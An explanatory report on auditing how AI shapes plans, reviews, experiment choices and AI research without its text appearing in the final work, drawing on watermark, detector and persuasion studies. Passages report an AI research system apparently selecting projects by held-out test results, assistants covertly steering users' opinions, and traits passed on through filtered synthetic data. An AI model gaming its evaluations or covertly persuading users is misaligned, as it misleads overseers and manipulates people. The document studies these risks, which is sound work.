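# Auditing AI influence on plans, reviews and other work that the final output does not show

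## How AI can shape work in which none of its text appears

Besides writing text and code, AI systems help people draft plans, rank options, review code and design experiments. This help can determine how a piece of work turns out even when none of the AI's text or code appears in it. Finding out how much AI contributed to a paper, program or decision therefore requires examining how people arrived at it, because the finished work may not show it. The problem matters most in AI research, where AI helps to choose and check the work that produces the next AI systems.

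Suppose a research team has ten candidate experiments and money for three. The team asks an AI assistant to rank them and runs the top three. People write all the code and, later, the paper. Before submission, an AI reviewer comments that a control experiment (a comparison run that would rule out another explanation for the result) adds little, and the team drops it. The paper contains no AI text, but the two AI systems helped determine which seven experiments were never run and why the control is missing.

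The paper is the final output, which is what the team delivers, publishes or deploys. In other settings it is a code change merged into a shared program, a decision or a trained model. The ranked list and the review comment are intermediate work products, meaning anything made on the way to the final output, including plans, sketches and experiment designs. Upstream influence is the effect of an intermediate work product on the final output, whether or not any of its content appears there.

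The assistant might answer a single request, or it might be an agent, an AI system that carries out a task over many steps with tools such as a code editor or a browser. In both cases, the evidence of what it did is in logs, which are time-ordered records of what people asked, what the system produced and what happened next. ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, requires a simple log from reviewers who use large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind chatbots. Under its *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews*, anyone who generates or edits part of a review with AI must report their own original assessment and their exchanges with the model.

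A provenance record is more structured and lists what went into an item, who or what made it, and through which steps. *Who Asked for This?* (Xiao, 2026) describes a writing tool that keeps such a record by storing each request to an AI agent with the exact text before and after. Xiao built it because a finished document shows only its last state, so a coauthor who finds an unfamiliar sentence cannot tell from the document who asked for it.

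### Influence is not authorship

Authorship concerns who produced the words or code, while influence concerns what would have been different without a contribution. A contributor can have much of one and little of the other. *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (Kim, Mindel et al., 2026) describes a hypothetical student who types every word of an essay although an AI proposed the thesis and restructured the key paragraphs. Another student dictates every goal and constraint and leaves only the writing to the model. A check for AI text would clear the first essay and flag the second. Goal-level attribution, which divides credit for what a piece of work sets out to achieve, would come closer to doing the opposite.

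In a public dispute in August 2026, Pangram, a commercial detector of AI text, flagged an opinion piece by the investor Stanley Druckenmiller in the *Wall Street Journal* as wholly AI-generated. Druckenmiller replied that of course he had used AI. His editor, Paul Gigot, argued that what matters is whether a piece reflects the author's own argument. That standard concerns AI's influence, and the published text could not show whether the piece met it. *IdeaLens* (Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues, 2026), which recounts the episode, points out that Gigot offered no evidence from the writing process, such as chat logs.

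Some conferences' rules now make this distinction. The *LLM Policy* of ICML, another large machine-learning conference, has two options for reviewers. The more permissive one lets them polish a review with AI but not ask it for a paper's strengths and weaknesses, for key points or for an outline. ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* requires authors to disclose using AI to propose or refine hypotheses or to give feedback on experiments, but only recommends disclosing its use to draft parts of the paper. The separation is imperfect, because disclosure is also only recommended for brainstorming and finding gaps in the literature, and either can set the direction of a whole project.

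### Six routes of influence

AI most plainly shapes such work when it supplies an idea that people carry out. The research organisation FutureHouse used Robin, a system of several agents, to look for treatments for dry age-related macular degeneration, a leading cause of irreversible sight loss. Robin proposed drugs, people tested them in the laboratory, and Robin analysed the data and proposed a second set. Ripasudil, a drug already used in the eye, performed best in the second round. FutureHouse says that the hypotheses, choices of experiment and data analyses all came from Robin. *Nature* published the work in May 2026 (Ghareeb, 2026, *Robin*). FutureHouse's announcement centred on Robin's role, but if it had not disclosed that role, a paper on ripasudil by human authors would have looked like any other.

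An AI can influence work by ranking ideas, even if it contributes none of its own. *CytoCoScientist* (2026) describes a system for biological research in which a language model compares hypotheses in pairs. It judges their fit with the research goal, scientific quality, mechanistic specificity, novelty and testability. The system converts the resulting wins, losses and ties into Elo ratings, as used in chess, where beating a strong opponent raises a rating more than beating a weak one. The top four hypotheses in each round are then tested against patient data. The model's order of preference is therefore set before any test, and a hypothesis ranked fifth is not tested, so the data cannot show whether its ranking was wrong. Google DeepMind (2026) describes a similar "idea tournament" in its Co-Scientist system.

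*When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce (2026)* argues that this kind of choice becomes the bottleneck of science once a system can produce thousands of defensible designs. It also cites a hypothesis-ranking benchmark on which the best automated method was far from reliable.

Omission hides the rejected alternatives, which a ranked list would at least show. The AI Scientist v2, a system that automates machine-learning research, develops several candidate projects and picks one to pursue or report. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) gave it five candidates per trial. When performance in training and validation agreed with performance on the final test data, the system picked the best candidate 82% of the time and never the worst. When the two did not agree, it picked the candidate with the worst training and validation results in nearly half of the trials. This suggests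 that it was choosing by the test results, which a sound procedure would not use to make the choice. A reader of the resulting report would see only the chosen project, not the other four.

An AI system can also frame the question that people answer. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial at ICLR 2025 that gave reviewers private AI feedback on their draft reviews. One reviewer had asked how a method performed on Llama, a family of language models. The AI pointed to Llama 2 results already in the paper and asked what else the reviewer wanted to know. The reviewer then asked about Llama 3 with a particular dataset, so the paper's authors faced a different question that contained none of the AI's phrasing. Another reviewer in the trial pasted the AI's suggested questions into the review word for word. In the ten-experiments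 example, the top three will probably differ depending on whether the assistant frames the choice as "which would raise accuracy most?" or "which could show that the idea is wrong?"

AI can shape existing work by criticizing it. Google offered authors at two conferences one review by its Paper Assistant Tool before they submitted, and the official referees never saw it. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) reports that 31% of 733 survey respondents at ICML ran entirely new experiments as a result. One author had to change and add seven or eight pages of technical content to fix a bug the tool had found. Authors also complained that the tool sometimes called sound proofs wrong. People have long influenced each other's papers in this way. *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026)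 observes that scientific feedback runs through channels that rarely leave a trace.

Approving is even harder to find afterwards, because an approval leaves the work unchanged. Blocking removes the item. This happened on a small scale in the ICLR trial, where language models ran automated tests on every batch of AI feedback before it went out. The feedback for 829 reviews failed, so those reviewers received none. Humans still mostly make the larger decisions about what to approve or block. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) treats feedback to authors as the lowest level of authority an AI reviewer can hold. It also reports that one conference gave a labelled AI review to each of the 22,977 main-track papers that entered full review. Jayaram and colleagues ask whether organisers would one day let AI make acceptance decisions outright.

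### Why inspecting the finished item is not enough

Watermarks, statistical detectors and signed credentials are widely used to trace AI content. A text watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in a model's choice of words. Since 2 August 2026 the EU AI Act has required providers of generative AI to mark what their systems produce, and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, adopted a version of SynthID-Text, a method from Google DeepMind. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) explains how the method works. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution. With the watermark on, it draws several candidates for each token, and a secret key combined with the preceding tokens gives each candidate a pseudorandom number. A knockout tournament then selects among the candidates, with the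 higher number winning each match. A detector with the same key recomputes the numbers for every token in a text and takes their mean. Over a long passage, a mean higher than expected by chance suggests that the model wrote the text.

In the ten-experiments example, the ranked list would carry this pattern but the paper would not, since people chose every word of the paper. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) confirms that the mark attaches only to words Claude chooses and that a complete rewrite removes it. Code is hard to mark even when a model wrote it, because exact syntax leaves few free choices. Nemecek and colleagues found that detection on code was near chance with both models they tested. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* also warns that marked text may rest on ideas from another source, and that the absence of a mark does not rule out AI involvement.

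Statistical detectors such as Pangram look for phrasing typical of AI. Rajendhran and colleagues tested detectors on stories with AI-generated ideas but human wording. They had computer scientists write 50 stories from outlines of AI-generated stories, without access to the originals. Pangram 4 flagged 8% of them, probably because of character names common in AI writing, and another detector, EditLens, flagged none. The researchers' own detector, IdeaLens, flagged 68%. It reduces a document to an outline of what its author decided to say and judges that outline.

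IdeaLens can therefore detect some of the influence an AI has by proposing ideas, provided those ideas survive in the text. The writers of the stories it missed had generally added events or details of their own. It cannot detect influence through ranking or omission. The ten experiments may all have been the team's own ideas, and the three that ran would look just as human if they had been picked at random. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) notes that human prose can resemble model output and that people can revise heavily AI-assisted prose until it reads like their own, so stylistic resemblance cannot establish a document's full history. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) adds cases in which unchanged sentences fell in differently labelled segments from one version of a text to the next. Those cases give no error rate, but they show that a passage's label can change while the work behind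 it stays the same.

Content credentials record some of a file's history. C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to Identify Synthetic and Non Synthetic Content* (2026) describes the format, which an industry coalition maintains. A credential contains statements about a file, such as which tool created it and what edits followed. A digital signature ties those statements to the file's exact content, so that later tampering with either can be detected. The format can also record which paragraphs of a document an AI wrote, and the prompts and reference images given to a generator.

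A credential describes how tools made or altered one file. The assistant's ranking neither made nor altered the team's paper, so the paper's credential could list only human edits and still be accurate. *Who Wrote This?* makes the related point that a valid signature does not prove the recorded history true or complete. Formats that mark which lines of code an AI wrote have the same limit, because a design that a team dropped on the AI's advice has no lines to mark.

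### Three questions for an audit

Auditors of upstream influence have to ask whether AI was involved, whether it changed the outcome, and whether the change was good. Evidence on one of these questions does not settle the others. If a team runs the three experiments that an AI ranked highest, a log of the ranking shows that AI was involved. But if the team already favoured those three, the ranking changed nothing. If it did change the selection, the three that ran may still have been worse than the team's own choices. Whether AI changed the outcome depends on what would have happened if its contribution had been absent or different, and no record of the actual work contains that.

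The ICLR trial provides separate evidence on whether AI feedback changed reviews, whether it improved them, and whether it affected which papers were accepted. According to the organisers' records, 18,946 reviews received AI feedback, and 26.6% of those saw a real edit afterwards, against 9.4% in a control group that got no feedback, so the feedback did change reviews. Two AI researchers compared old and new versions without knowing which was which, and preferred the new one in 89 of 100 cases. Thakkar and colleagues drew those 100 from reviewers who had taken up most of the suggestions, so the figure does not describe the average edited review. An auditor who treats the acceptance decision as the final output, rather than the review, would find no good evidence of influence. Acceptance rates were 32.3% for papers with at least one review selected for feedback and 30.8% for the rest, a gap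 too small to distinguish from chance.

Most evidence is more limited. The 31% of ICML respondents who said they ran new experiments were reporting on themselves, and there was no comparison group to show how many would have run more experiments anyway. Wang and colleagues had a comparison group: they sent authors private AI feedback on about half of 31,020 preprints, chosen at random. Those preprints had 12.55% more revisions within a month than the other half. That is only 0.005 extra revisions per paper, and a count of revisions does not measure whether the papers improved. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026), a study of the conference that gave every main-track paper an AI review, found that participants valued the reviews as thorough but also reported factual errors and misreadings in them.

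In the case of the dropped control experiment, an auditor could learn within minutes from a log whether AI was involved. To find out whether the comment changed anything, the auditor would have to establish whether the team would have kept the control without that comment. Whether dropping the control was a mistake depends on whether the paper's result holds up without it, and the surest way to learn that is to run the control experiment.

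## How AI suggestions affect people's choices, and why people misreport it

Asking a team is the quickest way to find out whether an AI comment made them drop a control experiment, but even honest people often answer such questions wrongly because of how suggestions influence them. A person who sees a suggestion starts judging it instead of searching for an idea of their own. They reword it and add to it, and later forget where it came from. Researchers have studied these steps mainly in people writing short texts, where software can record every suggestion and keystroke.

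### How a suggestion becomes part of someone's own work

Much of this research builds on *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), an experiment with GPT-3, a model several generations old. In the experiment, 1,506 people wrote a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The others had a writing assistant that suggested how to continue their text whenever they paused, with hidden instructions to favour one side. Independent judges labelled the opinion in each sentence. People whose assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely as the unassisted group to argue that it is good. The critical assistant had an equally large effect in the other direction.

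Convenience explains only part of this. Participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested words, and the effect was smaller but still clear among people who spent four to six minutes on their posts.

In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) analysed the logs of 1,291 usable sessions from that experiment to find out how the influence worked. They also interviewed 19 new participants, who wrote on the same topic and then explained their thinking while watching a replay of their session. The interviews suggest that the assistant interrupted people before they had worked out what they thought. Its suggestions appeared after about two seconds without typing, when writers are often planning the next sentence. One participant, a trained writer, said, "Well, now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence." The logs fit this account.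 Writers took 31% of their text from the assistant but finished only about 7.5% sooner, and Bhat and colleagues estimate that writers spent at least 37 seconds of a four-minute session evaluating suggestions.

Writers mostly accepted a suggestion if they agreed with it, even if they would never have made the point themselves. One had planned to write mainly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". After accepting a suggestion, people shortened it, swapped words or added examples from their own lives, but usually kept its point. Even rejected suggestions sometimes influenced what people wrote. Two participants who disagreed with the assistant wrote rebuttals on topics it had raised.

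The suggestions most clearly influenced which topics people wrote about. In the group with the critical assistant, addiction and distraction made up 18.6% of the suggestions and 14.5% of the finished text. Across both assisted groups, seeing at least one suggestion on a topic multiplied the odds of writing about it by 3.97. When Bhat and colleagues counted only text that people had written themselves, the odds were still 1.65 times as high. This is the kind of upstream influence an audit would look for, because that text contains none of the AI's words.

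Some of this association may exist because writers' topics influenced the suggestions. The assistant continued whatever the writer had typed, so someone who began writing about addiction would have received suggestions about addiction. But people were randomly assigned to assistants, so this cannot explain the differences in topic between the groups.

The interviewed writers nevertheless felt in control, because they could reject, edit or delete anything. One denied having been influenced, reasoning that they had turned down some of the suggestions. But the writers did not control which ideas the assistant offered. Similarly, a team with a ranked list of ten experiments can veto any of the top three and still never think seriously about the seventh. Bhat and colleagues deliberately chose an opinionated and intrusive assistant, and they caution that more neutral tools, or ones people consult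 in a separate chat, may have weaker effects.

### Forgetting the source

Xiao, whose writing tool stores each request to an AI agent, justifies keeping such records partly by citing a memory experiment reported in *The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2025). Researchers asked 184 people for solutions to problems such as plastic waste in the ocean, and then for a sentence about each solution. Participants took half of their ideas and half of their sentences from a chatbot, in all four combinations. About a week later, in a memory test they had not been told about, they saw their 40 sentences again, mixed with 20 unfamiliar ones, and had to say where each idea and each sentence had come from. The table gives the estimated error rates.

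| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Wrong about the idea | Wrong about the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 7.6% | 8.5% |
| AI | Person | 62.3% | 21.0% |
| Person | AI | 36.0% | 20.0% |
| AI | AI | 20.7% | 10.8% |

People were worst at identifying the source of AI ideas that they had put into their own words. They claimed most of these ideas as their own, which made them less accurate than random guessing. They were no more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, and their confidence averaged 80 out of 100 for these ideas, compared with 85 for work done entirely alone.

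More than half of the participants said that writing style could help them tell the source. This may explain the pattern, because a sentence in a person's own style suggests that the idea was theirs too. Style also misleads people in the other direction, and when the AI had put their own ideas into sentences, they credited it with 36% of those ideas. An honest disclosure can therefore also overstate what an AI contributed.

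These rates probably do not apply to major decisions. The ideas were about three words long, and each participant produced 40 of them in a little over an hour. A researcher is more likely to remember who proposed a project that took a year. The ideas in the experiment are more like the many small choices within a project, such as which baseline to use or which check to skip.

### Similarity as a test of influence

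An auditor who cannot rely on memory might instead compare the finished text with the AI's output. Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, tested how much this comparison reveals. They had 47 people read a short story by O. Henry and complete one analytical and one creative writing task, with AI help on only one. The AI help was a complete answer for the analytical task and a bullet-point outline for the creative task. They scored every response for similarity to the AI suggestion for that task, including responses by people who had never seen it. Those people's scores are a necessary baseline because any two texts about the same story will have something in common.

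All four measures were higher when people had seen the suggestion, but one of the increases was not statistically significant. Word overlap, the share of distinct words that the two texts have in common, rose from 0.093 to 0.108. Structural similarity, which compares words together with their grammatical roles, rose from 0.025 to 0.042. The match in sentiment on particular aspects of the story rose from 0.040 to 0.092. Similarity of meaning, which the researchers measured by having a language model turn each text into a list of numbers, rose from 0.642 to 0.676. If the suggestions had no effect, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 9% of the time, above the usual 5% cutoff. With only 47 people, the experiment could have missed a small real effect, and Welzel and Vincent treat all these results as exploratory.

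Even if the effect on meaning is real, it is too small to show whether the writer of a particular text saw the suggestion. The rise is about a third of the spread in scores among people who wrote without help, so many people who never saw the suggestion scored higher than many who did.

The outline left fewer measurable traces than the complete answer, although more people reported using it (22 against 15, in groups of nearly equal size). It significantly raised only the sentiment match. Across both tasks, 22 of the 37 people who used a suggestion said it gave them direction, while 10 said it gave them wording. Similarity measures seem to detect influence best when it is closest to copying, which is also when an auditor needs them least. They also require a copy of the suggestion, and a ranking or an approval may contain almost no text to compare.

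Changes in meaning are easier to measure when the AI edits the text itself. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Jaques (2026) had language models revise essays that people wrote in 2021, and found that the models changed the meaning significantly even when asked only to correct grammar. The original essays were available for comparison. Similarly, an auditor who has a team's draft from before the AI was involved is in a better position than one who has only the suggestion and the final paper.

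### From wording to opinions and decisions

An assistant can influence what people write without changing what they think, so Jakesch and colleagues also surveyed their participants after the writing task. Of those with the favourable assistant, 45% said that social media is good for society, against 35% of those who had written alone. Few had noticed any pressure, and even among people whose own view the assistant opposed, only 30% found its suggestions unbalanced and about 20% thought it had affected their argument. AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023) quotes Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, as saying that co-writing "doesn't really feel like I'm being persuaded". The team found the same effect when it repeated the experiment with another topic.

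A larger follow-up, *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024), reached the same conclusion in two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people in total. The work appeared in *Science Advances* in March 2026. Participants' attitudes moved towards the AI's position, and most did not notice that the suggestions were biased. The issues included the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that the suggestions had more effect than ready-made arguments, and that warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not prevent the shift.

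The main evidence against a large effect is a longer experiment outside the laboratory, Kalla (2026), *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. It randomly assigned 3,160 people to different chatbots, one of which covertly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. After eight weeks, that chatbot had shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about one percentage point on a yes-or-no question. A single, openly persuasive conversation shifted them by 0.36, or 21 points. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, since chatbots cannot force people into such conversations. At work, however, people start these conversations themselves when they ask an AI about a choice they have to make.

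In a trial that Anthropic published in October 2026, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 specialists in causal inference, the statistics of cause and effect, to evaluate an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative (*Who's Aligned to Whom?*). The specialists worked with Claude Code, an AI coding agent. The analysis involved four choices, each with two defensible options. One choice was whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost (Turner, 2026, *AI advice and expert judgment*). A coin flip determined which option the agent would favour, and the agent then made the best honest case for it. The participants did not know about the coin flip.

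They chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if it had no influence. Those who had already taken a side were 53 percentage points more likely to switch if the agent disagreed with them than if it agreed. The four choices also seem to have influenced the conclusion. The researchers could predict 82% of the final recommendations to expand or end the programme from the agent's favoured options alone, compared with 61% by always guessing the more common recommendation. The agent also favoured one of the two recommendations, again chosen by coin flip, but this had a smaller effect of 17 percentage points that could have been due to chance. An auditor who checked only the agent's advice about the conclusion could therefore have missed most of its influence.

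Afterwards the specialists could mostly recall what they had decided, and over half felt that the recommendation was more theirs than the agent's. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent. A specialist who finds an argument convincing will naturally give it as the reason, so the omission need not be dishonest. But nobody reading the justifications could have known how much the agent had influenced the choices.

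The trial was small and its client was fictional. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) also reports that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started. But the main effect is large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation. Of the studies here, this trial most closely resembles how researchers use AI.

### What conversation logs show about later actions

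Experiments show that advice can change decisions, but not how often it does so in ordinary use. The largest study of real conversations covers only distortion of the user's beliefs, values or actions. Anthropic used a model to rate the potential for such distortion in each of about 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. Action distortion means that someone acts against their own values, for example by sending a partner a message that Claude drafted and that they do not really mean. The potential for it was severe in about 1 in 6,000 conversations and mild in about 1 in 47. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), the full paper on the study, reports signs that action distortion had actually happened in 0.018% of conversations, or about 1 in 5,600.

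These figures are weak evidence of how often AI advice changes what people do at work. They exclude changes that fit the user's own values, as most changes of plan on a research project would. Anthropic also filtered out purely technical conversations, such as help with coding, before rating the rest.

A more general limit of chat logs is that they stop when the user leaves. Anthropic says that it sees only snapshots and cannot confirm harm. Its evidence that users acted on the advice came from those who said so in the conversation, often with regret, such as users who wished they had not sent a message. The count would therefore miss users who followed the advice without mentioning it, and it might include users who falsely said they had followed it. Logs also cannot show what users would have done without the advice. Anthropic suggests learning more through interviews, analysis across several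 sessions and randomised trials.

### What self-report is worth in an audit

People often want this influence and benefit from it. In the conversations that Anthropic studied, users typically asked what they should do and accepted the answer with little resistance. They rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion more favourably than average, although ratings fell below average where users seemed to have acted against their own values. The farming trial found more concrete benefits. 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial, says that 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. The median time also fell from 90 minutes to 65. The agent settled most of the specialists' choices, but it also seems to have helped many of them avoid serious mistakes. An auditor who treated every accepted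 suggestion as a failure of judgement would discourage help that improves the work.

The specialists could also reasonably call the recommendation their own, because they had heard the arguments, could have rejected them, and would have had to answer for the result. But responsibility for a decision is separate from its causes, which people report much less reliably.

Self-report is most useful for finding out whether someone used AI at all. In Welzel and Vincent's experiment, 37 of 47 people readily said they had used the suggestion. Self-report is weak evidence of where an idea came from, and weaker still of what would have happened without the AI. In the same experiment, 28 people said they would have answered differently without the suggestion, but nobody can check that from their answers. Surveys that ask laboratory staff how much AI contributes to their work have the same weakness.

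Public disputes about AI writing tend to depend on the claims that people are worst placed to make. Requarth (2026), in *Feels like thinking*, compares Druckenmiller's defence of his opinion piece with that of Santiago Schnell, then provost of Dartmouth College, after Pangram flagged a newspaper column of his. Both maintained that the ideas were their own. Requarth asks whether a person can know this, and the memory experiment suggests that a sincere claim is only weak evidence that the ideas were the person's own.

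An auditor would do better with an exposure record, which shows that a particular person or agent saw a particular AI output before making a choice. The logs that Bhat and colleagues used include this, since they show when each suggestion appeared and what the writer typed next. An exposure record is much more informative when paired with a note of what the person preferred beforehand. ICLR already asks reviewers who use AI for their original assessment, and Herdagdelen and colleagues suggest that agents could ask for the user's view before giving their own. For the dropped control experiment, a dated plan that included the control, written before the AI reviewer's comment arrived, would be better evidence than the team's memory a year later.

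## Where AI enters AI research before the published result

A record of who saw which AI output, and when, helps an auditor only if they know which choices to examine. AI research involves a great many choices, and few are visible in the published paper or trained model. An auditor can look for them using Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), which divides AI research into six phases (decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate) and more than sixty tasks. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, modelled this classification on O\*NET, a standard description of about 1,000 US jobs and the tasks they involve. The group compiled it from earlier literature and brainstorming and calls it a first attempt. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) has since used the same phases to classify the work of the company's own agents.

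### Six phases, and what each can hide

The first phase is deciding what to work on, what to continue and where to put resources. If an AI system persuades a team to stop a line of work, nobody writes a paper about that work or trains a model with it. OpenAI says people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. But they may do so after reading an AI's ranking of the options.

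Designing covers research ideas and engineering specifications. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a project in which Claude agents designed every experiment on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The researchers scored progress as the share closed of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing, although the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. People chose the problem and the scoring. Anthropic published the agents' role, but if an engineer had rewritten the best method by hand, the resulting model would contain no agent-written code and no record of the failed designs that had narrowed the search.

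AI involvement is easiest to see in the building phase, which produces code and datasets, because people can count the lines of code an AI wrote. Code review is less visible. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer checks proposed changes for bugs and security flaws before they join the shared codebase. When an engineer fixes a bug it found, the merged code contains the fix but not the review comment that prompted it. Anthropic estimated from past claude.ai incidents that reviewing every change this way would have caught about a third of the bugs behind them. Datasets can also hide AI influence, because an AI that filters training examples shapes the model partly through the examples it removes.

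The running phase includes training and testing models, and keeping the hardware and public services working. Epoch AI includes in this phase the job of watching a training run, catching problems and returning the run to a healthy state. At Anthropic, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude some text about the problem and access to the computers, and in about two hours Claude traced the crashes to a single debugging setting and confirmed a fix. Anthropic says this would normally take two to three days. A model trained on those machines afterwards would show no sign of the repair. The same is true of more consequential advice, such as advice to restart a run from an earlier point or abandon it.

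During analysis, an AI might summarise a batch of experiments and dismiss a small improvement as noise, so that nobody follows it up. It might also choose the measure the team uses to compare two methods. The farming trial with Claude Code showed how much such choices can affect a final recommendation.

Communicating includes sharing findings, feedback, status reports and decisions. A research manager may read an AI summary of a month's experiments instead of the results, and then give one team more computing power. The summary may have left out a rival team's experiment, but the paper that the chosen team publishes will not mention the experiment or the summary. Epoch AI points out that AI systems may not need to write memos for each other if they have other ways to communicate. Without those memos, an auditor would lose one of the few kinds of intermediate work that people can easily read.

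### Epoch AI's automation scale

The authors also rated how far they think current AI automates each task, from 0 to 5.

| Rating | Label | Division of work |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not used | AI adds nothing |
| 1 | Marginal | AI is occasionally handy for looking things up, brainstorming or polishing text |
| 2 | Assists | AI speeds up or improves parts of the task; a person mostly drives and reviews everything |
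| 3 | Collaborates | AI does large pieces under close direction; a person makes the decisions and joins the pieces together |
| 4 | Leads | AI does most of the task from a high-level request; a person supervises, corrects and approves |
| 5 | Autonomous | AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

Epoch AI calls these ratings quite subjective and invites better methods, such as laboratories' internal benchmarks. The scale is also hard to use for auditing influence because it measures how much of a task AI does, which can differ greatly from how much AI affects the result. Brainstorming belongs at level 1, where AI supposedly does not change how people work, but a single brainstorming session can supply the idea for a year-long project. An AI could also reach level 5 at formatting tables without changing any finding.

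Ratings of individual tasks are more useful here than an average. The authors divided tasks that need research taste more finely, for example by making the decision whether to scale up a particular training recipe a separate task. A high rating on that task would be a strong sign of upstream influence, whatever the ratings of the other tasks.

In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). If "leads" means what it does on Epoch AI's scale, people still supervised and approved that work. The company-wide percentage does not show whether Claude led infrastructure repairs or the choice of experiments.

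### What OpenAI and Anthropic count

OpenAI reports that until June 2026, agents in its research organisation ran for less total time than its staff worked. By mid-August, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI processing a day at the prices outside customers pay, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. OpenAI counts everyone in the research organisation as a researcher, including managers and infrastructure staff, and its figures cover most but not all agent use.

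OpenAI also sorted its coding agents' output tokens by type of research work. In January the largest category was code for research and infrastructure. By August every category had grown, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring runs. High-level planning remained a "minimal fraction" of the output.

As AI has provided more technical help, researchers have begun getting advice from agents that they used to get from colleagues. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours for colleagues whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Researchers also posted less in a main internal channel for asking other teams for support. Others can later find advice that a colleague posted in a shared channel, but an agent's advice may exist only in the log of one researcher's session.

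Agents still need a good deal of steering. OpenAI grouped researchers' tasks by how long a person would need to do them, and used an AI classifier to judge whether agents succeeded. In the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. This figure counts a one-line correction the same as a complete change of approach. In the rest of these tasks, a sizeable minority, the agent made every choice without human correction, and the researcher may never have learned what the alternatives were.

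Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before Claude Code launched in February 2025. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic cautions that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

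The share of code written by AI also depends on whose code is counted. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said earlier that AI was writing 90% of the company's code, but added that this was true of many teams but not all. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* estimated that only a minority of teams had reached about 90%, and that the company-wide average for merged code was closer to 50%.

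### Why token and code shares misstate influence

Suppose an agent writes a 2,000-token plan for a project, and other agents produce 2,000,000 tokens of code, test results and reports while carrying it out. The plan makes up about 0.1% of the total tokens, but it may have determined which method the project used, which comparisons the agents made and when the work stopped.

If AI wrote a plan like this for every project in a laboratory, planning would still account for about 0.1% of all tokens. If AI wrote the plan for only one project in ten, the share would be about 0.01%. Both are minimal fractions, so OpenAI's finding about tokens cannot establish whether agents do very little of the planning or nearly all of it. The company's statement that people set its priorities supports the first possibility.

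Planning's share of the tokens can shrink as each plan becomes more important. If agents become able to carry out twice as much work from the same plan, the plan's share falls by half while the amount of work it guides doubles. A laboratory that gives agents increasingly long projects could therefore report a falling share for planning even as plans influence more of its work.

AI can also influence research with even fewer tokens. An AI reviewer can approve an experiment in one word, and an assistant can shape a plan by leaving out an option, which takes no tokens. OpenAI's statement about planning concerns output tokens, so an agent that reads hundreds of pages of results and recommends one next step adds only the recommendation to the count. Sorting tokens by type of work is also uncertain, because an agent that changes an experiment's design while writing its code may produce tokens that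 look like coding.

Large token counts can also exaggerate an AI's influence. An agent may watch a training run for days without anything going wrong, or write thousands of lines that the team throws away. It may also write a program that an engineer has specified so closely that any competent programmer would have produced much the same thing.

The share of code written by AI has the same weakness as authorship checks on essays, because it measures who typed the code, not who designed it. Counts of merged code also omit projects that a team abandoned. Anthropic's 80% figure shows that Claude writes most of the code, which is consistent with the company's judgement that Claude is still well behind people at choosing goals.

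Crediting the plan with all 2,000,000 tokens would be no better. People may have set the goal, and any other plan would also have required a lot of code. No division of tokens can show what the team would have produced under a different plan.

### Training data as a hidden route

AI can also shape a new model through training data that appear unrelated to the traits it picks up. Developers increasingly train models on data that other models generate, and they can filter out unwanted content. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pick up another model's traits even from data filtered this way, an effect known as subliminal learning.

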